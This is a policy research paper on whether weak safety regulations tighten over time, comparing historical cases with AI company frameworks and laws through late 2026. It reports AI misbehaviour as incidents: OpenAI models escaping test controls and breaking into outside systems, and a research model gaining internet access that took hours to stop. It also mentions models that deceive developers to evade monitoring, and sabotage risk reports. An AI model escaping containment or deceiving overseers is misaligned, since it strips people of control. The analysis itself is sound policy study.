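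VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that the other companies took less specific positions that day. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's call for a pact to keep humans in control. Parekh (2026) points out in *AI: Pacing 2.0* that OpenAI named no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement. OpenAI could support such a plan without giving up much.

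Anthropic's proposals only partly match the prediction. Anthropic already had evaluators inside the company when it proposed requiring them everywhere. But Amodei also wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, about four to six times Anthropic's own waiting period of 14 days. A company trying to keep the rules at its current practice would not ask for a longer wait than its own.

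Such a company would also want a federal law that stops states from going further. In its June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) argued that Congress should override state laws only if the federal rules are at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures, and then only narrowly. It also argued that compliance should not protect a company from lawsuits. Both positions leave room for later tightening. However, Anthropic also said that governments could begin with lighter enforcement and revisit that choice, and it is unclear whether rules that start this way tighten or become entrenched.

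A firm risks little by asking for a strict law when none is close to passing. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers liable for some catastrophic harms. Anthropic asked for weaker enforcement and, after the bill was amended, said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it. A year later Anthropic endorsed a milder bill that requires large developers to publish the kind of safety policies most of them already had. These positions fit the prediction better than the November proposals do.

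### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He wrote that the requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. Sacks has said that product liability should discipline AI companies instead (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

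The fixed-cost argument is sound economics, but it depends on whom the rule covers. Anthropic's June framework would apply only to developers that meet two conditions:

- They train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations.
- They earn more than $500 million a year from AI, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

Nearly every start-up would pay nothing, as would a business that customises a small model. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) estimated that only five to ten American firms build frontier systems. If the threshold holds, the rule gives small firms an advantage over large ones. Stigler's theory allows for this, since he noted that politics gives small firms extra influence. Under the oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refineries could import 11.4 percent of the oil they used, while the largest could import only 3.8 percent.

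The threshold shifts the problem to the firms just above it. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 4 percent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but only 0.04 percent for one that earns $50 billion. The cost would therefore weigh most on the companies best placed to challenge the leaders. The threshold may also change. Anthropic wants an agency to review it every year, and expects that dangerous models may become cheaper to train. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates already worry about small models that anyone can download and modify. Exempting these models weakens the charge of capture but does not address the risk, while covering them would prove Sacks largely right about the cost.

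### Smaller and open-weight developers

Open-weight developers, which publish their trained models for others to run and change, object to the cost of compliance and also to rules they cannot comply with. An early version of SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut down their models, but nobody can do this to copies on other people's computers. Legislators later limited the requirement to copies the developer controls.

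The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, but many start-ups opposed it. They built products on Meta's free models and feared that Meta would stop releasing them if it could be liable for what others did with them. Exempting small developers doesn't remove this risk for start-ups, because the supplier they depend on is large. Large supporters of open models also have their own interests. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and Parekh describes its chief executive, Jensen Huang, as Amodei's opponent on open-source AI throughout 2026.

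### Motive and merit

Some critics of AI companies want regulation but don't want those companies to design it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but adds that Anthropic is currently winning the race that Amodei wants to slow. A company in the lead has a reason to support rules that slow every company down.

Amodei's defenders can reply that a company's motive doesn't settle whether a rule is good. Ending CFC production protected the ozone layer whether or not DuPont made money from the substitutes. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's point that a rule can improve safety and still favour large firms. For example, proving that a new drug is safe and effective is much easier for a big company than for a small one. The critics can be suspected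 of self-interest too. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and venture capitalists invest in the kind of company he wants to spare.

The reply is right, but motive still helps to show which parts of a rule to read most closely. In the tobacco law, the date that decided which products could stay on sale affected later competition more than the law's stated aims did. The corresponding details in an AI law would be the coverage threshold, the list of approved evaluators and the form of evidence the regulator accepts. If a law copied the format of the safety documents that the leading companies already publish, those companies would have little trouble complying and good reason to defend it later.

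## Regulator capacity and the other conditions compared

A regulator needs the means to change a rule, whatever established firms want. Regulator capacity consists of staff, expertise, money and information, which determine what a regulator can find out and get done, and legal powers, which determine what it may do with the results. More staff would have helped in only some of the historical cases, though people often blame weak rules on understaffed agencies.

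### Capacity and authority

The FDA had too few staff and too little authority to regulate medical devices. More reviewers would have helped it demand full applications for old types of high-risk device, but it would still have lacked the authority to make a manufacturer compare its product with the best one on sale.

Limited staff and a heavy burden of proof are harder to separate at OSHA, because meeting the burden takes up staff time. Even if OSHA doubled its staff and worked at twice its past pace, it would need more than 135 years to replace the exposure limits it tried to lower in 1989. Congress could speed this up far more by reducing what OSHA has to prove.

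Leadership also matters, but its effect is limited. Wagner and colleagues attribute a 1986 spike in OSHA's revisions to a new administrator, John Pendergrass, who had worked in industrial hygiene and made toxic exposures a priority. A court threw out the 1989 attempt he led to update hundreds of exposure limits at once.

Most research on staffing measures speed, which is easier to measure than strictness. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2003 that the FDA approved new drugs faster when it had more reviewers, whether taxpayers or drug companies paid for them. The best evidence on strictness comes from the European Central Bank (ECB)'s re-examination of banks' risk models, in which about 100 staff made an existing rule much stricter. The ECB already had the power to demand changes, so in that case it had lacked staff.

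Agencies that can investigate but not make rules have a mixed record. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American transport accidents but can't write rules. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) reports that the NTSB has made well over 10,000 recommendations and that the responsible authorities have carried out more than 80 percent of them. The Chemical Safety Board has much the same power to advise, but it asked OSHA to issue a dust standard and the EPA to list ammonium nitrate, and neither agency did. The difference therefore probably lies in what the regulators have to prove before they can act, and in how much the public cares about plane crashes.

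### Leaving the checks to industry

An understaffed regulator can let firms, or people they pay, do some of the checking. The best evidence on this arrangement comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013 by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan. Factories there chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings rechecked. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

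Private checking can work if the firm doesn't choose or pay the checker, but somebody still has to run the fund that pays the checker and recheck the readings. The FAA delegated most of the certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing's staff. Delegation can also weaken a regulator over time, because its employees get less practice at the work they hand over.

### Rules that plan for their own revision

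Bennear and Wiener, in *Instrument Choice for Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies*, distinguish two kinds of adaptive regulation. In planned adaptive regulation, the regulator has to act each time the rule changes, as the EPA does with its air quality limits. In intrinsic adaptive regulation, the rule changes automatically. Their example is a carbon market run by north-eastern American states, which releases extra permits from a reserve when the price passes a set level. An intrinsic rule needs little capacity from the regulator once it is in place, but its designers must know enough at the start to choose the threshold. It can also loosen automatically, as the carbon market does when permits get expensive.

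Planned adaptation is rare in practice. McCray and colleagues collected 32 American initiatives for reviewing existing rules and looked for programmes that both commit to a fresh review and gather new evidence for it. They eliminated more than half because they could not confirm that the initiative had happened or had changed any rule substantially. Six of the eliminated initiatives were promises to review rules every two, three or five years. The American road safety regulator published a series of studies of its past rules, but its staff knew of no rule it had adjusted as a result. Fodouop (2023) proposes that the same agency adapt its rules for self-driving cars in response to crash data, and argues that it would first have to build the necessary expertise.

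Only five programmes passed, covering air pollution, aviation safety, drug safety, and human and animal nutrition. McCray and colleagues note that outsiders imposed planned adaptation on the agencies, which mostly did not want it. Officials said their budgets barely covered new rules, and that changing course looks weak. They also objected, more fairly, that it is hard to make firms spend money complying with a rule that may soon change. In all five programmes, the people who assess the evidence are separate from those who decide whether to change the rule.

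A fixed review date can create capacity. If people expect a rule to be permanent, they have little reason to pay for research on whether it works. With reviews of the particle limit coming up, Congress gave the EPA more research money than the agency had requested, and a ten-year programme studied the questions those reviews would have to address. Regular reviews can stop when funding runs out, as happened with the recommended intakes of vitamins and minerals. Scientists used to review these about every five years, but the programme lost its core funding in 1995, and reviews now happen only when enough sponsors can be found. One on vitamin D and calcium needed nine government agencies as sponsors.

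### Whether officials obey review clauses

Lori Bennear and Jonathan Wiener report in *Pursuing Periodic Review of Agency Regulation* (The Regulatory Review, 2021) that at least 40 American laws require agencies to review rules repeatedly. About half set an interval, and the rest use a term such as "periodically". Agencies comply inconsistently, but their staff suggested that a review is more likely if a law requires it and specifies the number of years between reviews. Bennear and Wiener argue that reviews should be more frequent where knowledge changes quickly and less frequent where they cost a lot. Few laws explain how Congress chose the interval.

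Since 2015, British ministers who make regulations affecting business have had to include a review clause or explain why not. In April 2025, the blog of the government's Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC, 2025) reported 85 overdue reviews and published a league table of the departments responsible. The publicity evidently helped reduce the number to 47 by December, but RPC's *Progress stalls on post implementation reviews* (2026) found it still at 47 the following May, partly because new reviews had become overdue.

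A completed review may not change the rule either. RPC's *From review to reform* says that reviews too often find a regulation not working as well as it should, "and yet nothing changes". When a review does lead to change, it may loosen the rule. RPC's *Post-implementation reviews* (2025) promotes the reviews as a way to help cut the administrative burden of regulation by 25 percent. Wiener and Bennear's *Institutional Roles and Goals for Retrospective Regulatory Analysis* (2019) points out that the usual review, in which an agency examines the relevance and cost of one of its own rules, is mainly good for making that rule cheaper.

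Formal reviews also account for very little revision. In the sample Wagner and colleagues studied, more than 99 percent of revisions came about in other ways, often because a regulated company asked for a change.

A sunset clause is stronger than a review clause because the law expires unless legislators renew it. WFD (2022), a report from a British body that supports parliaments abroad, relays a warning that such clauses can make legislators careless about the first version because they expect a later review, which may be perfunctory. But the threat of expiry is often real. A study of Israeli legislation, summarised by Oxford Law Blogs (2017), found that most temporary laws did expire.

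American states have used sunset laws since 1976, mainly to review agencies. Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* associates them with a 27 percent rise in economic output per person within ten years. That estimate is too large to believe, and it shrinks when the researchers leave out poorly matched states. The more useful finding is that the gains tapered off after about five years, perhaps because agencies learned how to survive a review. The study did not measure safety.

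What expires matters a lot for safety. If nobody renews a safety rule, its protection ends, whereas a firm whose approval or exemption expires loses its permission and has to make its case again.

### The cases side by side

The table simplifies thirteen cases from the earlier sections. The capacity ratings are judgements, since no common measure covers agencies this different. "Covered" means new requirements could apply to existing products or installations.

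| Case | Initial weakness | Burden of revision | Installed base | Review clause | Incident shock | Capacity | Established firms | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | Comparison with any earlier device | Regulator, type by type | Large, exempt | None | Hips, mesh | Low | Opposed | Entrenched, with a few types tightened |
| US coal plants | Old plants exempt | Regulator, plant by plant | Large, exempt | None for the exemption | None | Medium | Opposed | Entrenched |
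| US workplace limits | 1968 list | Regulator, chemical by chemical | Large, covered | None | Few | Low | Divided | Entrenched, with a few limits tightened |
| US nuclear plants | Older designs | Regulator, with exceptions | Large, covered | None | Three Mile Island, Fukushima | High | Opposed costly changes | Tightened after accidents, then slowed |
| French nuclear plants | Older designs | Operator | Large, covered | Every 10 years | Fukushima | High | One state-owned operator | Tightened slowly |
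| Bank capital | Banks' own risk estimates | Regulators, by agreement | Large, covered | None | 2008 crisis | Low, then higher | Opposed | Tightened, partly reversed |
| Ozone treaty | Cut of only half | Two-thirds vote binds all | Fairly easy to replace | At least every 4 years | None, but alarming science | High | Opposed, then supportive | Tightened quickly |
| Paris Agreement | Self-chosen pledges | No one can reject a pledge | Very large | Every 5 years | None | Good science, no power | Divided | Early gains, then a stall |
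| US fine particles | Limit of 15 | Regulator, ignoring cost | Large, covered | Every 5 years | None | High | Opposed | Tightened, application delayed |
| EU diesel test | Laboratory test only | EU institutions | New cars only | No deadline | Volkswagen | Medium | Opposed | Entrenched for 6 years, then tightened |
| US drugs | No proof of safety or effectiveness | Company, for new drugs | Mostly covered from 1962 | None | Sulfanilamide, thalidomide | Low, with outside help | Mostly opposed | Tightened |
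| British offshore platforms | Detailed equipment rules | Operator | Covered | Periodic, for each case | Piper Alpha | Higher after the disaster | Accepted it | Tightened |
| US chemical accident rules | Few checks on causes | Regulator | Large, covered | None | West | Medium | Opposed | Tightened and loosened by turns |

None of these conditions was sufficient for lasting tightening. The disaster at West did not produce it, and neither did the Paris review cycle. The NRC had plenty of expertise and still rejected its staff's proposal for filtered vents. Neither an incident shock nor a review clause was necessary. The ozone treaty and the particle limit tightened without an incident shock, and the bank and drug rules tightened without a review clause. Support from established firms helped the ozone treaty, but several rules tightened over such firms' objections.

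The closest thing to a necessary condition for tightening is that the regulator can meet or avoid the burden of justifying a revision. The three most entrenched rules all required the regulator to justify changes separately for each device type, plant or chemical. Where a rule tightened broadly, there was usually an easier way to revise it. The NRC could invoke adequate protection, the EPA could ignore cost, and the ozone treaty's members could outvote a reluctant minority. Industrial chemical regulation fits this pattern too, since the EPA's asbestos ban came only after Congress had lightened the agency's burden of proof.

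This reading has two problems. First, when a rule has tightened, it is easy to find in hindsight some way in which the burden was manageable. Second, OSHA tightened its silica and beryllium limits under the full burden, so even a very heavy burden does not strictly rule out tightening. It mainly limits how many rules a regulator can revise.

For French reactors, new American drugs and British offshore platforms, the company or operator had to make the case for safety. Requirements tightened in all three cases and have stayed tighter. This is encouraging for safety cases, which also put the burden of proof on the company. But that burden may not have caused the tightening. A government willing to place it on an industry might have been strict anyway, and each of these regulators could also refuse permission or impose conditions.

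The size of the installed base seems to matter less than whether the rule covers it. Regulators tightened the rules for French reactors, banks and old drugs even though each was a large installed base. Regulator capacity matters most for whether stricter written rules have any effect. A regulator can also use outside capacity, as the FDA did when National Academy of Sciences panels reviewed thousands of old drugs for it.

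Thirteen cases can't settle much about which conditions matter. Seven yes-or-no conditions can combine in 128 ways, so most combinations never appear in the table. The cases are also famous, and their conditions tend to occur together because a disaster often brings a regulator money, staff and new powers at once. The outcome also depends on the date chosen for judging it. In 2007 Basel II would have counted as a loosening, and in early 1989 OSHA's limits would have counted as a success.

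### Three closer comparisons

Pairs of similar cases are more informative than the whole table. American and French reactors use similar technology, both countries have expert regulators, and both reacted to Fukushima. The two countries differ in who has to justify an upgrade and in whether a review is due every ten years, and France has required more. But France also has a single state-owned operator, which could also explain the difference. Europe's filtered vents came long before the 2014 EU directive, so the directive can't explain that part of the difference.

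The ozone treaty and the Paris Agreement both have scheduled reviews and strong scientific advice, so these features can't explain why the ozone treaty tightened so much faster. The availability of substitutes is a more likely explanation, because the ozone treaty itself made slow progress on methyl bromide, which was hard to replace.

The comparison between private and legal exposure limits is the most closely matched of the three. OSHA and ACGIH started from mostly the same numbers and could read the same research afterwards, but only ACGIH has kept its list up to date. ACGIH relies on committees of volunteers and has far fewer resources than OSHA, so a lack of staff probably doesn't explain the gap. The burden of proof explains it better, although ACGIH's limits are only recommendations, which gives employers less reason to fight them. But legal force alone doesn't prevent a limit from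 being tightened, since California's binding limit for carbon tetrachloride is a fifth of OSHA's.

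## How AI safety requirements have changed since 2023

AI safety requirements have a much shorter history than the thirteen cases above. The first company framework dates from September 2023, and California's SB 53, the first American state law on frontier developers, took effect in January 2026. But some requirements have changed often. Anthropic revised its framework eight times between October 2024 and July 2026, whereas OSHA has not changed most of its exposure limits since 1971.

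### Company frameworks

In a company framework, a developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what safeguards it will have in place before it trains or releases a model with those capabilities. Twelve developers have published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, and each developer decides when to change its own. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them.

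The table marks each change as tighter, looser or unclear. These marks are judgements. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy has two rows because it became tighter in some respects and looser in others.

| Company | Version | Main change | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.0, September 2023 | Promised to pause if safeguards were not ready in time | Baseline |
| | 2.0, October 2024 | Tests every six months instead of every three | Looser |
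| | 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes | Tighter |
| | 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| | 3.0, February 2026 | No general promise to pause alone | Looser |
| | 3.0, February 2026 | Regular risk reports covering all deployed models | Tighter |
| | 3.2, April 2026 | Anthropic's oversight trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Tighter |
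| | 3.1, 3.3 and 3.4, April to July 2026 | Clarifications, and a new definition of the threshold for chemical and biological weapons | Unclear |
| OpenAI | First version, December 2023 | No release of models still rated above "medium" risk after safeguards | Baseline |
| | 2, April 2025 | Persuasion no longer tracked, and requirements may change if a rival's do not match | Looser |
| | November 2026 document | Safety review before each new stage of a model's use | Tighter |
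| Google DeepMind | 1.0, May 2024 | Dangerous capability levels, with plans for responding to them | Baseline |
| | 2.0, February 2025 | Recommended security level for each capability level | Tighter |
| | 3.0, September 2025 | Harmful manipulation added, and safety-case reviews extended to some internal uses | Tighter |
| | 3.1, April 2026 | New capability levels and stronger security against misuse | Tighter |

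Anthropic made two of its changes when it was having trouble with a requirement or was about to face it. It disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and it then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. In May 2025, it made what it called a minor change to the security standard, eight days before first applying that standard to a model, Claude Opus 4. Both changes may have been sensible, but a regulator would probably have asked for a better explanation.

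The February 2026 rewrite, Version 3.0, matters much more. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry. Anthropic now promised to hold a model back only if it was ahead of its competitors and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. It argued that if careful developers paused alone, less careful ones would set the pace. That argument may be right, but it will apply for as long as Anthropic has competitors, so the old promise is unlikely to return unless a government imposes it on everyone.

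Anthropic's duty to explain its models' risks was growing at the same time. For a model that could automate certain AI research work, the old policy would have required an "affirmative case" about the risk of misaligned goals, which is close to a safety case. Two weeks before rewriting the policy, Anthropic said it was increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had reached this threshold. It had therefore promised to write a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model reached the threshold.

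OpenAI's framework explicitly allows it to "adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without similar protections (*OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI*, 2025). OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's. These conditions offer some protection, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. Anthropic and DeepMind also link their commitments to what competitors do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors, and DeepMind warned in version 2.0 of its framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Bank regulators used much the same reasoning when they postponed the output floor.

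The written requirements in DeepMind's framework have tightened most steadily. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the latest version, welcomes the higher security standard but notes that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with little outside accountability.

### California, New York and the EU

The three main laws all build on these frameworks.

| Law | Baseline | How it can change | Change so far |
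|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents within 15 days | A state department recommends new definitions every year from 2027, and the legislature decides | None through its own review process |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Much the same, with 72 hours to report incidents | The legislature amends it | Looser before taking effect |
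| EU AI Act, general-purpose models, in force since August 2025 | Assess and reduce "systemic" risks; report serious incidents | The European Commission can change the coverage threshold, and must review the whole act by August 2029 | Unclear |

SB 53 applies most of its duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. A developer must write a safety framework, follow it, review it every year, and publish its reasons for any material change within 30 days, but the law doesn't set how safe its models must be. The legal baseline is therefore largely whatever the company has written, and the company can loosen it by changing its framework, without a vote in the legislature.

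This also gives a company a reason to promise less in the document that the law covers. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. It said its older Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements. A company can reasonably want to avoid being sued over a voluntary promise, but if a state can enforce only the narrower document, the company can drop its more ambitious promises whenever it likes.

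Legislators adopted this model after a stricter one failed. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), state bills moved towards transparency and away from liability partly because of the controversy over SB 1047, the bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024. New York also weakened its bill, the RAISE Act. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set penalties of up to $30 million for repeated violations. New York's governor negotiated changes that removed the ban and cut the maximum penalty to $3 million.

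The EU act is stricter because it requires developers to reduce risks as well as describe them. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses systemic risk. Most of the detail is in a voluntary code of practice from July 2025, which developers can follow to show that they comply. Signatories have to reassess their own frameworks at least once a year, and can justify some models by comparing them with an earlier reference model.

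The EU AI Act gives general-purpose models already on the market in August 2025 until August 2027 to comply. This exemption expires, unlike the one for existing American coal plants. SB 53 has a smaller exemption. Developers must publish a report when they release a new or substantially changed model, but not for models they had already released.

The EU has postponed other parts of the act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. It proposed an even later date for AI built into regulated products. The duties for general-purpose models kept their original start date, and the Commission's power to enforce them began in August 2026.

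The Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold by itself unless the European Parliament or the member governments object. This is one of the easiest revision procedures in any of these laws, and the Commission can use it to loosen the act as easily as to tighten it. Full reviews are slower, taking place every four years. Anthropic revised its framework eight times in less than four years.

### The OpenAI pauses

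In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped the controls on an internal security test and broke into systems at Hugging Face. OpenAI called this a "warning shot". The escape fits the definition of an incident shock, though nobody was hurt.

OpenAI changed its practice within weeks. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the slowdown to the July incident and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. OpenAI had stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company was also preparing another version of its safety framework. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to reach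 the Critical level, which requires stronger safeguards during development as well as at release.

The second pause followed another failure to isolate a model. On 20 September a research model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. The fullest account is an article in the Japanese newspaper 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A monitoring system detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but stopping the job took another two and a half hours.

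In November, OpenAI set out its new rules in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from isolated research to use by staff, and another before public release. Frontier models are trained without internet access, and OpenAI can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The 35 seconds begin only when someone gives the order, so this measure alone would not have prevented most of September's delay. An automatic stop is more useful because it halts a job as soon as a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet. Any employee can also propose that OpenAI make an incident public, and the internal safety group settles any disagreement among staff.

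This is the clearest example of tightening in the AI record, and it happened much faster than most of the legal changes that followed historical disasters. OpenAI also lost training time because of it, which is better evidence of a stricter rule than a longer document would be. But OpenAI's own committees oversee the safety reviews, and the company can change the procedure as quickly as it introduced it. In September, OpenAI described full safety cases as a goal it was still working towards.

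### How METR checked Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the rate of progress in AI capabilities, so that two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace would take one. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less definite in the private version, where its best estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of 2 but it considered a higher figure plausible. METR, which read the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators.

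On 5 November METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found that Anthropic's report had understated the acceleration and that the company had plausibly already crossed its early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations of future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The timing suggests the review had some influence, although Anthropic may have reached the conclusion independently.

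The terms of outside review improved within a few weeks. For METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on Anthropic's internal report alone, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. For the November reviews, METR saw extensive private data and could disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it might help other developers move faster. That is a fair reason, since speeding up competitors would make the problem worse, but the redactions mean that outsiders mostly have to trust METR's judgement. A government reviewer with a legal right to the evidence would at least not need the company's permission to see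 it.

### The federal proposals of December 2026

The incidents have not yet led to a US federal law. By mid-September, two senators were pressing for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*), but none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

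*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals that were under consideration by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | What it would fix in law | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Independent organisations check developers | How safe a model must be, since there would be no binding federal standard |
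| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | No advanced model can be released without approval; independent organisations check it | The design of the evaluations |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft (Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators work inside companies; developers are liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties | The safety standards, and any limits on how fast capabilities grow |

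Of these bills, the SAFE AI Act would require the most and is the only one with a Republican sponsor, Maloy. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would apply from July 2028. However, the government could start issuing emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately after passage.

All three proposals leave much of the detail to a regulator. This would let the government tighten standards without a new law, but a later administration could loosen them the same way. Their effect would also depend on the regulator's staffing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on an earlier OpenAI plan for federal testing, argues that such a requirement is only as strong as the testing agency's capacity. It adds that with only about five frontier developers,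 government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. This argument favours the SAFE AI Act's approach over the other two.

The executive branch has acted before Congress. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach to releases. A White House body called the SI Force has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. A later president could drop both policies much more easily than a law.

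### How a federal minimum can become a maximum

Federal preemption means a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. A federal safety rule without preemption is a minimum, because states can require more. If the federal law forbids states to require more, the rule becomes the maximum that any American government can require until Congress changes it.

A federal draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, shows how this could happen. It would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that these could include three state laws on frontier developers. The draft was stricter than California's and New York's laws in some ways, such as covering certain incidents that had not yet harmed anyone, as Future of Privacy Forum's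 *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. But its definition of an incident left out models that deceive their developers to evade controls or monitoring, which the state laws include. Developers would have had to report both kinds of incident if the draft had not also barred states from requiring reports of such deception.

A single national rule would spare developers from having to satisfy many different state laws, some badly written, and would draw on the federal government's greater knowledge of national security threats. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal framework proposed so far, but judged that its sweeping preemption would make it harmful overall. That judgment seems right for a weak first version. States have so far passed AI safety laws and Congress has not, so preemption would block the legislatures most likely to tighten the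 rule.

Recent federal proposals would restrict state AI laws much less than earlier ones. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years (Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*), but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the plan. The June 2026 draft reduced the period to three years. The original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would have overridden only new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosure, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. None of the three December proposals overrides stronger state laws. But preemption could return as a concession to get a bill passed, much as Congress attached the 737 MAX waiver to a spending bill.

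### Whether requirements have tightened so far

In the table of company frameworks, seven changes tightened the frameworks and four loosened them, but this count is misleading because Anthropic's decision to drop its general promise to pause matters more than several of the smaller improvements combined. Companies now have to test, write and disclose more than in 2023, and outsiders can check more of it. However, their promises to stop were getting weaker until August 2026. OpenAI has since stopped twice, which suggests that an actual escape can influence a company more than a threshold written years in advance.

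No laws of this kind existed in 2023, so these are progress, but they don't show whether a weak AI law tightens after it passes. The one clear change to an adopted text, in New York, weakened the law. As with the "regulatory ratchet", governments have added new requirements more readily than they have raised existing ones.

Three years is also too short to find much entrenchment. OSHA's exposure limits would not have looked badly out of date in 1974, three years after they were adopted. The first scheduled test in the United States comes on 1 January 2027, when California's Department of Technology must send the legislature its first recommendations on SB 53. Its review covers the definitions of which models and developers the law applies to, but not how much the law should require of them.

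## Whether the historical patterns apply to AI safety cases

Some of what happened with hip implants and banks could easily happen with AI safety cases. The history of coal plants is less relevant because AI developers replace most of their models within a few years.

### Comparison with a reference model

The EU's code of practice (reproduced in part in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*) lets a developer do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The developer still has to assess the model, but doesn't have to bring in outside evaluators before release or give others free access afterwards. If the model is similarly safe or safer for every risk the developer has identified, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates to the EU's AI Office.

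A model qualifies if it meets three conditions:

- The developer does not "reasonably foresee any materially different systemic risk scenario" from those of the reference model.
- It scores no higher than the reference model on relevant quick tests, "within a negligible margin of error". The developer can disregard minor increases in capability that cause "no material increase in the systemic risk".
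- The developer knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that is likely to raise the risk materially.

The reference model must either have gone on sale before the code appeared in July 2025 or have completed the code's full assessment, in which the developer itself decides whether the risk is acceptable. The developer must also know the model well and have no other reason to think it unsafe.

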